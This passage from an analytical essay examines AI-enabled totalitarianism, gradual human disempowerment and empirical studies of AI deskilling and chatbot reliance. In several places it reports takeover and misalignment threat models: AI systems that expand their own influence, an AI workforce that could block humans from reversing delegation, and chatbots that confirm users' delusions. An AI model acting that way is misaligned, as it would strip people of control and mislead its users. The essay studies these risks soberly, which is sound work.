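Domestic AI gives a ruler the least control over people outside the country. Wars with other states ended Hitler's regime and many others. Free neighbours also matter in peacetime, if Caplan is right about their effect on a ruler's successors. A government that buys its surveillance systems abroad also depends on foreign firms for updates and spare parts, at least until it can make its own.

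AI could weaken this protection by giving one country a decisive military or economic lead. Clare raises this possibility but thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, notes that no totalitarian state has ever come close to doing so. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on a highly simplified calculation. Caplan, quoted by Econlib (2008), gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Both admit that their estimates involve a good deal of guesswork. Caplan also warns that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarian rule, since a world government has no free neighbours.

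Djuve and colleagues write that "all political regimes eventually die," although some of the regimes in their data still exist. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that an oppressed population would evolve ways to resist over many generations. The paper claims that an AI with fixed goals would be too rigid to keep up, and that an AI that adapted would not keep the same goals. But an AI might change its methods while keeping its goals, as a chess program changes its moves while its objective stays the same. Resistance could also take a very long time to evolve, since a hundred human generations span about 2,500 years.

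Even a regime that still needed some human soldiers, officials and workers could outlast most of its subjects. If a dictatorship used AI to last 80 years instead of 14, it would not be permanent, but most people who were adults when it began would die before it ended.

### What recovery capacity could do at each stage

Seizing power and entrenching it are separate steps. A group might seize a government in a day but need years to replace the people who can still undo the coup. The opportunities for recovery shrink as the group replaces them.

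| Stage | What the rulers still need | What recovery capacity could do |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure, over hours or weeks | Control of communications, command posts and key systems | Backup communications, manual controls and a reserve chain of command could help officials to resist |
| Consolidation, over months or years | Technicians, police, taxpayers and foreign suppliers | Food and fuel in private hands could help people to keep up a strike |
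| Entrenchment | Almost nobody's cooperation | Supplies could help people to survive or hide, but not to remove the rulers |

Preparations for a cyberattack or a war could be quite useful at the first stage. If plotters have taken over the military's AI systems, officers who can still communicate without them can find out who else is refusing orders. But officers with backup equipment could also side with the plotters, and the plotters could use a reserve command post themselves.

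The second stage is a partial exception to the argument that stockpiles are useless without a collapse. Suppose a general strike would force the rulers to negotiate after six weeks, but most households have only two weeks of food. Another month's supply could decide the outcome. The extra food would help only if the strikers held it themselves and the rulers still needed their labour. A central grain reserve under government control would help the government outlast the strikers.

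By the third stage the factories and farms are still running, and people no longer have any labour or loyalty that the rulers need.

People outside the regime's reach could change that answer. If the regime controls only one country, exiles can keep alternative institutions and trained officials ready, and foreign states can apply pressure or win a war, though a state armed with AI might be able to deter every outsider. A war would be a shock, so stockpiles and plans for rebuilding would be useful, but only after foreign armies had removed the rulers. Preparing for what comes next would also matter, because democracy has seldom followed when force ended an autocracy.

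If the regime covers the whole world, the only people outside its control are those it has failed to find. A hidden refuge could keep a few of them free, but they could do little to free everyone else unless the regime first failed for some other reason.

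## Could people lose influence step by step with nobody taking it from them?

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A group that wanted to entrench itself would try to end that need, but the need could also fade without anyone intending it. When a hospital buys software that reads scans, or an army orders drones because they cost less than infantry, each then needs slightly fewer people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that enough decisions like these could permanently disempower humanity, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

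Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems depend on human work. A government that starves its people runs short of taxes and recruits, and an official given a monstrous order may refuse to carry it out. The researchers think this unintended influence is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

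If AI does the work instead, the unintended influence disappears. People can still vote and shop, but their choices have less effect on institutions that no longer need people. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, such as keeping people on their screens as long as possible, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Because the economy, culture and the state depend on one another, trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely. By the end, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, even if they object.

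People could lose influence this way without anyone trying to take it from them, but only if AI can replace people at nearly everything and those who decline to use it fall behind competitors who do.

### Workers and customers

Most people's economic influence comes from their work. Employers have to offer terms that workers will accept, and firms compete for the money those workers spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people across almost all cognitive work, including any new jobs that growth creates. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would then lose business to firms that replaced theirs with AI. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI might soon take over, so skilled people could become scarce even before employers stopped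 wanting them.

People could lose influence this way without getting poorer. Suppose households buy 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. Over several decades, output grows tenfold to 1,000 units, while household purchases double to 120. Households can afford twice as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 60 to 12 percent. Firms that used to compete for shoppers now sell mostly to one another, so they mostly build what other firms want.

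### Culture that no longer needs people

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how much a successful idea can harm its followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thriving communities in nineteenth-century America and have since dwindled to a handful of members. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what a culture produces, an idea could spread among them without doing its human followers any good.

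*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a related loop. Developers train language models on what people write and do, the models then influence what people write and do, and developers train the next models on the result. Developers can filter out AI-generated text or keep archives from before AI, but a clean archive doesn't remove AI's influence on how people behave now. The paper also warns of a "monoculture of advice." If a million people ask the same model how to handle a quarrel with a neighbour, they may all get similar suggestions, and nobody sees the pattern because most of those conversations are private. The paper says the long-run effects are unknown.

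The argument is weakest on culture. People can still choose what to read, and AI-generated films and essays could as easily encourage them to guard their influence as to give it up. Most people today hold values that would have shocked their ancestors, but cultural change like this is a loss of influence only if people's own judgment no longer guides it, which is hard for an outside observer to establish.

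### Taxes and voters

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources rather than from taxing their people. Many of these states take little notice of their citizens. A state that got its revenue from AI could take even less, because it would not need people as soldiers or officials either.

Revenue alone does not determine whether people keep their influence. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway, like other oil states, still needs human workers, so its example shows only that democracy can survive when a state loses one reason to depend on its people.

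Changes in the economy and the state could reinforce each other. Suppose, for example, that wages total 100, AI companies' profits total 20, and the state taxes both at 30 percent. Parliament then passes a law that makes it easier to replace staff with AI. Wages fall by 10 and AI profits rise by 12, because the machines produce more at lower cost. Further laws have the same effect.

| Laws passed | Wages | AI profits | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
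|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 36.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 80 | 44 | 37.2 | 65% |
| 4 | 60 | 68 | 38.4 | 47% |
| 6 | 40 | 92 | 39.6 | 30% |
| 8 | 20 | 116 | 40.8 | 15% |

Revenue rises with every law, so a finance ministry that watched only the total would see steady improvement. After the fourth law, AI companies pay more tax than workers do. A minister drafting the fifth law has more to fear from companies that threaten to move abroad than from workers who threaten to strike, so the minister is likely to favour replacing more workers.

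Elections could stop this process, because people who have lost their wages can still vote, and each law adds to their number. They could elect a party that promised to stop the replacement, or one that taxed AI profits more and shared out the money. Sharing the money would keep them comfortable, but they would then depend on the state for payments, whereas the state used to depend on them for taxes.

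This chain of events also requires votes to lose force. They might if AI companies paid for most political campaigns and AI systems supplied most of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that links like these make the economy, culture and the state drift together. One system can sometimes correct another, as when governments regulate companies or public anger brings down a government. Such corrections become harder if all three are moving in the same direction.

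Mutual reinforcement does not always run away, though. Suppose people first lose 5 of their 100 points of influence, and each loss causes a further loss r times as large. As long as r is below 1,

total loss = 5 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, people lose 10 points in all before the process stops. If r is 0.9, they lose 50. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that one loss would cause another, but these reasons don't establish how large r is. Nobody has measured the thresholds in the models with tipping points either.

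In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they care about. He also described a separate danger, in which AI systems that try to expand their own influence become dominant and cause sudden breakdowns. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such systems.

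### The gradual story that ends in a blackout

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is easy to confuse with gradual loss of human influence because it also describes a process that builds up over years and has no single culprit. Chin, for instance, combines the two under "gradual loss of control," although they end very differently.

Kasirzadeh sets out the accumulative account in a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER," which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of global wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts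 crash already fragile financial markets, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

Resilience can help in this scenario because there is a shock to respond to. Manual controls might keep parts of the grid running, and stored food would help people through the blackouts. Measures taken before the attack would help too, because the earlier harms matter mainly for how badly they weaken society before it happens. Gradual disempowerment involves no such shock, and the grid keeps running throughout.

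Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains how a failure could become global, but not why the survivors would be unable to rebuild. Whether the collapse was permanent would depend largely on their ability to recover, so the same stockpiles and spare skills could decide the outcome of Kasirzadeh's scenario but make little difference to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

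Confusing the two could lead to the wrong response. Chin suggests managing much of the risk downstream, by controlling how society integrates AI and making sure people's socioeconomic needs are met. Meeting those needs would remove one source of unrest in Kasirzadeh's story, but in the milder form of disempowerment, people already have what they need and are losing influence anyway.

### Would people put up with it?

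Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and omit negative feedback, which counteracts it. People organize against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, creative industry unions have gone on strike for rules on AI use. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

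Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, which predicts that people who see a threat to a freedom they value will try to restore it. Opposition could begin long before AI can do most jobs, because people respond to what they expect. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which this anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, they could therefore prevent it from coming true. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because countries would react differently.

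Resistance appears in both accounts, so the charge that they use only positive feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh includes local recoveries in a diagram of the accumulative path and discusses thresholds beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, but objects that they assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent it. A fairer complaint is that both accounts include too little about when resistance would succeed.

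That complaint matters a great deal for how likely disempowerment is. In the calculation above, if backlash cut r from 0.9 to 0.5, the total loss would fall from 50 points to 10. A successful movement might even win back influence people had already lost, a possibility the formula leaves out.

But resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the status quo, delaying change for decades or setting a society's path permanently. People whose jobs or incomes depend on AI companies could also mobilize to defend the system, forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political connections.

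It is also unclear whether comfortable people would revolt. The Luddites were defending their livelihoods, and threats to livelihoods have most often driven this kind of protest. In the milder form of disempowerment, living standards hold up, so people would lack that grievance. Reactance, the urge to resist losing a freedom, could still motivate them, but only if they notice which freedom they are losing. That can be harder to notice than a factory closing, because a voter may never learn that a minister has stopped reading letters from the public.

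When people fight back, they create an event that a gradual loss of influence otherwise lacks, such as a general strike or a disputed election, which has a date and shows everyone that something is wrong. Jedlička's critique is therefore a reason to think a loss of influence without any such event is less likely, but it doesn't change what recovery capacity could do if one occurred. Jedlička also thinks society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest erupts seemingly "out of the blue," and by then the protesters might have passed the point of no return.

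### Wouldn't a loyal AI warn its user?

Suppose developers solve alignment and everyone has an AI that faithfully serves them. Before adopting a new system, a company director could ask their AI whether the board would still have any real say in ten years. If the answer was no, the director could choose another system. This objection does not depend on people being public-spirited, because shareholders and politicians generally want to keep their own power. Humanity could then gradually lose power only if its AI advisers gave bad advice, which would be a familiar failure of alignment.

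Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome even if developers can align an AI with a given user, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power in a vicious cycle.

Good advice might not stop people from giving up influence step by step. In a simple game, each of 100 firms decides whether to replace its staff with AI. Doing so earns the firm's owners 5, but the owners of every firm, including that one, lose influence over society worth 0.1 to them. An honest adviser would tell each firm's owners that replacing staff leaves them 4.9 better off, whatever the other firms do. If all 100 firms do so, each firm's owners gain 5 but lose 10, so they end up worse off than if none had.

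Honest advisers would point this out too, and could help negotiate an agreement much faster than human lawyers. But if 90 firms signed and 10 refused, the owners of each firm that refused would be 4 better off, while those of each firm that signed would be 1 worse off. Somebody would have to enforce the agreement, presumably a government that still had reason to care what people wanted. Loyal advisers would make disempowerment less likely, especially early on, but they could not replace such a government.

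*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even an AI that can only talk gains control over its user's decisions as the user stops second-guessing it. A safety check before launch might confirm that no single answer could do much harm and still miss this risk, because the AI's earlier answers can lead the user to stop questioning it, and its later answers can then do more harm.

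Aligning AI with what people want now may not be enough to preserve their influence. Someone who would rather have a free evening than study a ballot paper might ask an AI to make their political decisions, and an AI aligned with that wish would do it.

### Could people keep their influence by owning the machines?

People could lose their jobs and still direct the economy if they owned the companies that replaced them. Shareholders already profit from firms whose daily work they barely understand, and they can spend the money on art, charity or politics. If people owned all the AI companies, they would receive the surplus from an automated economy and could use it for human ends.

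This depends on people keeping what they own. Suppose people hold 99 percent of all capital, and AI-run organizations with no human owners hold the other 1 percent. Both earn a return of 10 percent a year, but people spend half of their return while the organizations reinvest all of theirs. The organizations would own half of all capital after about 99 years. With a return of 30 percent, it would take about 37 years.

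The law could prevent this by refusing to let AI systems own property. All reinvested profits would then belong to people, and voters worried about concentrated wealth could tax the biggest savers. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. If a company pays most of a state's taxes and supplies its courts' software, a small shareholder might have trouble winning a case against it.

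Many people own no shares at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at those two dangers rather than an important danger of its own. The paper makes a partial exception for AI that is moderately misaligned but does not seek power, a case it compares to Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe.

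This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose their influence. If a thousand families owned every AI company and kept control of them, some humans would still be in charge. But the objection offers much less reassurance to everyone else, who would have lost their influence without a coup and could not get it back with stored grain or spare generators. Sienicki and Sienicki's proposed measure of human agency, which runs from 0 to 1, does not capture how influence is distributed among people, so a high score could describe either a democracy or rule by those thousand families.

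### Delegation and control

People can hand over a task without losing control of it. An airline passenger who cannot fly a plane still decides where to go, and a minister with capable officials can achieve far more than one who does everything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, accepts that deferring to an AI is not necessarily disempowering, or even a problem.

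The share of tasks that AI performs is poor evidence by itself that people have lost influence. It matters more whether people can check the work and give it to someone else. A minister, for example, can dismiss a bad official because other people could do the job.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how that option could disappear. People delegate to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and the combined system becomes much more powerful than they are. They have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to reverse the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversal, counting the AI workers as people.

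The AI workers would resist only if they had aims of their own, so that part of the story assumes some misalignment. If the AI were perfectly obedient, people would still face the other obstacle, the lack of an alternative. People could order the machines to stop, but they would then have to go without food deliveries and electricity until enough humans had learned to provide them.

People could begin to lose influence well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If the teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work doesn't reflect the values that people working without AI would have brought to it. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from human values while people still had their jobs, so the change would not show up in employment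 figures.

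## What do studies of AI in use show about erosion so far?

Signs of erosion may appear before employment figures change. Researchers have looked for them in doctors' skill, office workers' duties, the decisions people bring to chatbots and the range of subjects they raise there. To find out whether a loss in any of these is hard to reverse, someone also has to take the AI away and see what recovers.

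### Doctors working with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because doctors already have a standard measure of it, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, which usually raises the rate.

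*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had been using AI performed without it. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

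The AI may not explain the whole drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 74 percent more examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may miss more, and the new patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in that period, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period, although this difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection with or without the AI, but the figures would also fit doctors having become less attentive and the AI only partly making up for it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also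 warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths. Because the clinics kept using the AI, the Polish data can't show whether the doctors' detection would have recovered without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team measured detection slightly differently, as the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The table compares unassisted detection in the two countries. An odds ratio below 1 means detection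 got worse.

| Doctors | Before AI | Unassisted, after exposure to AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, leaving an odds ratio close to 1. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so more of that phase's results came from doctors who had found more polyps from the start.

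The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because both sets of figures are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The interval for experienced Norwegian doctors includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues did not test anyone without AI during the AI phase, so they could not distinguish doctors who kept their skill throughout from doctors who lost some and quickly regained it. In either case, there was no clear lasting loss.

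The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes another study that found no decline in unassisted detection. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already had a detection rate of at least 25 percent got better even when the AI was off. The team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as most marked among less experienced doctors, which cannot be right, since Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones.

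Doctors may lose some skill within months of starting to use AI, but the evidence is inconsistent, and nobody has shown that such a loss is hard to reverse.

### Employees who supervise AI

Office work has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so evidence from companies is mostly descriptive. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarizes a study by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2023 and 2025, the group conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and held events with representatives of more than 50.

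Where these companies used generative AI, professional and technical employees did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising it. Lawyers who used to search piles of documents for similar clauses now reviewed what the AI had found. Some customer service staff monitored customers' conversations with a chatbot. Armstrong and Shah compare the change to earlier automation, such as autopilots in the 1950s and computer-controlled milling machines, which turned machinists from operators into overseers.

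Supervising machines can be a skilled job or a dull one. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind automated equipment in factories often earn less. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of generative AI on the skills companies required. Some tools let people do a task with less skill, while others needed employees who knew the subject at least as well as before. Managers had a lot of choice about which kind to adopt.

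This changes what people do, but does not clearly reduce their skill or influence. Lawyers would count as supervisors whether they have kept control, because they can check and reject the AI's work, or lost it, because they approve whatever appears on the screen.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), which reported the MIT findings that October, also describes an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, supervisors could gradually come to approve everything. This is an argument about what could happen rather than a measurement.

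One of the MIT findings is closer to a loss of independence, though it concerns firms rather than employees. Many companies built their own AI tools at first. One staffing company made a program for writing job descriptions, even though it expected to find a cheaper one on the market soon, because it wanted its staff to learn how such tools worked. As vendors offered more products, companies became less willing to spend their engineers' time on building tools. Expertise became concentrated in the AI companies, and their customers felt less pressure to develop it themselves. One office equipment supplier, however, considered selling the AI software it had developed.

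A company that no longer understands its AI tools is in a weaker position to bargain with the vendor and may struggle to tell whether a rival product is better. But it can still hire people who understand them, or switch vendors. Armstrong and Shah also describe buying as a reasonable choice for firms whose strength is in retail or insurance rather than software.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Most of the companies were large and among the leaders in their industries. MIT Sloan's summary lists executives, managers and employees among the people interviewed, but Armstrong and Shah say they often spoke to managers rather than the frontline workers whose jobs had changed. A manager may not know, or may not want to say, that a team can no longer do its work without AI. Google also helped pay for the research.

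### People who let a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how people use a chatbot to make judgments, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a user's true values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a user who asks the AI to write every message to a partner and sends each one unchanged may or may not be acting against their own values.

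This definition leaves out most loss of skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. A person can also be disempowered without losing any skill, for instance by letting a chatbot settle a question of conscience.

An AI model rated each conversation, and severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented facts, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily. About 1 in 2,000 conversations showed signs that the user had come to believe something false and, often, had acted on it. About 1 in 5,500 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it.

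Small rating errors matter when events are this rare. More than 95 percent of the AI's ratings came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but one step is the difference between moderate and severe. If the AI wrongly rated just 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. The figure could also be too low, because an initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

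The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations about private life. About 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. People influence the economy and the state mostly through work and politics, so conversations about society and culture, where the rate was roughly 5 percent, are probably more relevant to the argument about gradual disempowerment than those about relationships.

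The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025, and it rose even within the riskiest subjects. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. As models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple mistakes, which would have raised the share of emotional conversations in the sample even if they had not become more common. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again by the end of the year.

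Users gave these conversations higher approval than average. Those who had come to believe something false also tended to be pleased, while those who had acted against their own values were less satisfied than average. Companies that train AI on users' approval could therefore reinforce the problem. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people would prefer, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

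Some users relied on the chatbot so heavily that they asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate reliance, the user seemed to have nobody else to turn to. These people might find it very hard to stop. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time, so they don't know whether the chatbot made people dependent or people who were already struggling turned to it for help, or how many later stopped.

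### Do chatbots narrow the range of ideas?

Even if few people hand their judgment over to a chatbot, many could drift toward the same opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as models and their users learn from each other. Each new version of a chatbot repeats views it learned from its users, who mistake them for independent confirmation and become more confident. In effect, users count their own opinions twice, and then again after each further round of training.

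In their mathematical model, one AI exchanges beliefs with N − 1 users about some unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. Every time beliefs travel from the AI to the users and back, the confidence that comes from mere repetition is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and people's beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence can come in, and people become certain of something false. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after 50 round trips the echo is almost 14,000 times as strong.

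Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak because, with 100 users, each weight only has to be above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI gives each person's view the same weight however many users it has. If the AI instead divides its trust equally among them, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the expression reduces to λ₂. People would then have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows.

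The false belief is also less permanent than "lock-in" suggests, because errors in the model become permanent only if people go on trusting the AI. If people in the example became more sceptical and both weights fell to 0.09, the echo would shrink by 19 percent on each round trip and return to its original strength after about 45 round trips. Evidence would then gradually correct the belief.

In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and the same small model played all of them, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

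The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the ideas in these conversations into a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. They focused on morality, politics and religion.

Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on conversation change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version had caused it. The trend bent downward at all three, although for one of them the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity.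 When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a decline, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

This evidence is suggestive, and Qiu and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They measured the diversity of ideas in people's messages, which can fall without anyone changing their mind. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot is good at summarizing sermons but bad at theology will stop asking it about theology. The data end after a year, so they cannot show whether diversity would return if people used chatbots less.

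### Dependence on AI is different from lock-in

"Lock-in" has another meaning in some of this research. In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it to mean excessive reliance on AI, which leaves people less skilled and less able to function independently. They argue that this lock-in is already emerging among individuals, in societies and at the national level, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it far more dangerous.

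They are concerned with what happens when AI becomes unavailable or somebody tampers with it. Either would be a shock, and a society would need the capacity to recover. Hospitals could keep paper procedures and have staff practise them, and companies could keep a second supplier or run a simpler system on their own machines. In October 2026, for example, EconoTimes reported that the Russian company Yandex had no date for fully restoring its cloud service after attacks on three data centres. A warehouse whose AI ran on such a service would need another way to work until the service was restored.

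The Norwegian trial is slightly reassuring. After the researchers removed the AI, the doctors found polyps about as often as they had before they first used it. But they had learned the job without AI and knew it would be removed. A sudden AI failure would be a harder test in a hospital where nobody remembered working without it.

Dependence on AI and permanent lock-in can occur separately. A hospital that cannot work without AI is not locked in if it still changes supplier every two years, dismisses managers who chose badly and votes on how to use the next system. A country whose people had kept all their skills could be locked in if AI police enforced a constitution that nobody could amend. Dependence makes lock-in more likely, though, because people who cannot do without a system have less power to change it.

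If better engineering meant that AI never failed, most of the danger that Kim and colleagues describe would disappear. But people would also lose the practice that outages forced on them in Park and colleagues' simulation, and they could keep gradually losing influence without interruption.

### From individuals and firms to a whole society

When a person or a company loses a skill, others usually still have it. A clinic whose doctors had become careless could hire a colleague from a clinic without AI, or send its staff there to retrain. A whole society can recover a skill only if someone has kept it and people have the power to put it back into use. A study of 19 doctors or 20 companies, however well designed, cannot test whether a society would meet those conditions.

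A society could also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Suppose that doctors work for 30 years, that one in thirty retires each year, and that hospitals start to train every newcomer with AI always on. After 15 years, half of all doctors would be unable to work well without it, and after 30 years all of them would be. Researchers who tested any one doctor at the start and end of a career would find no decline. The Norwegian trial required participants to have done at least 100 colonoscopies, and Okumura and colleagues included no beginners, so neither study tested this. Hospitals could prevent the loss fairly easily by having trainees do some examinations without AI. They could also reverse it while experienced doctors were still around to teach.

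These studies also leave out the parts of influence that don't depend on skill. If a hospital's AI could do every colonoscopy by itself, its doctors might have no bargaining power even if they were as good as ever at finding adenomas, and that loss wouldn't show up in a test of their detection rates. Similarly, the research on chatbots covers how people form opinions but not whether governments respond to those opinions.

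The studies were also short compared with gradual disempowerment, which might take decades. The Polish comparison covered about six months, the WildChat data a year and the Norwegian trial less than four years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI that can replace people at nearly everything, and the polyp detectors and chatbots in these studies were far from that. The lack of any permanent loss so far is therefore to be expected whether or not their argument is correct.

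## Have societies noticed and reversed slow decline without a collapse?

People have had to notice slow changes in fish stocks, disease, climate and government, and they have sometimes reversed them. Although these changes had nothing to do with AI, they are a better guide than short studies of AI in use to whether a society can recover what it loses over decades.

### Noticing a slow change

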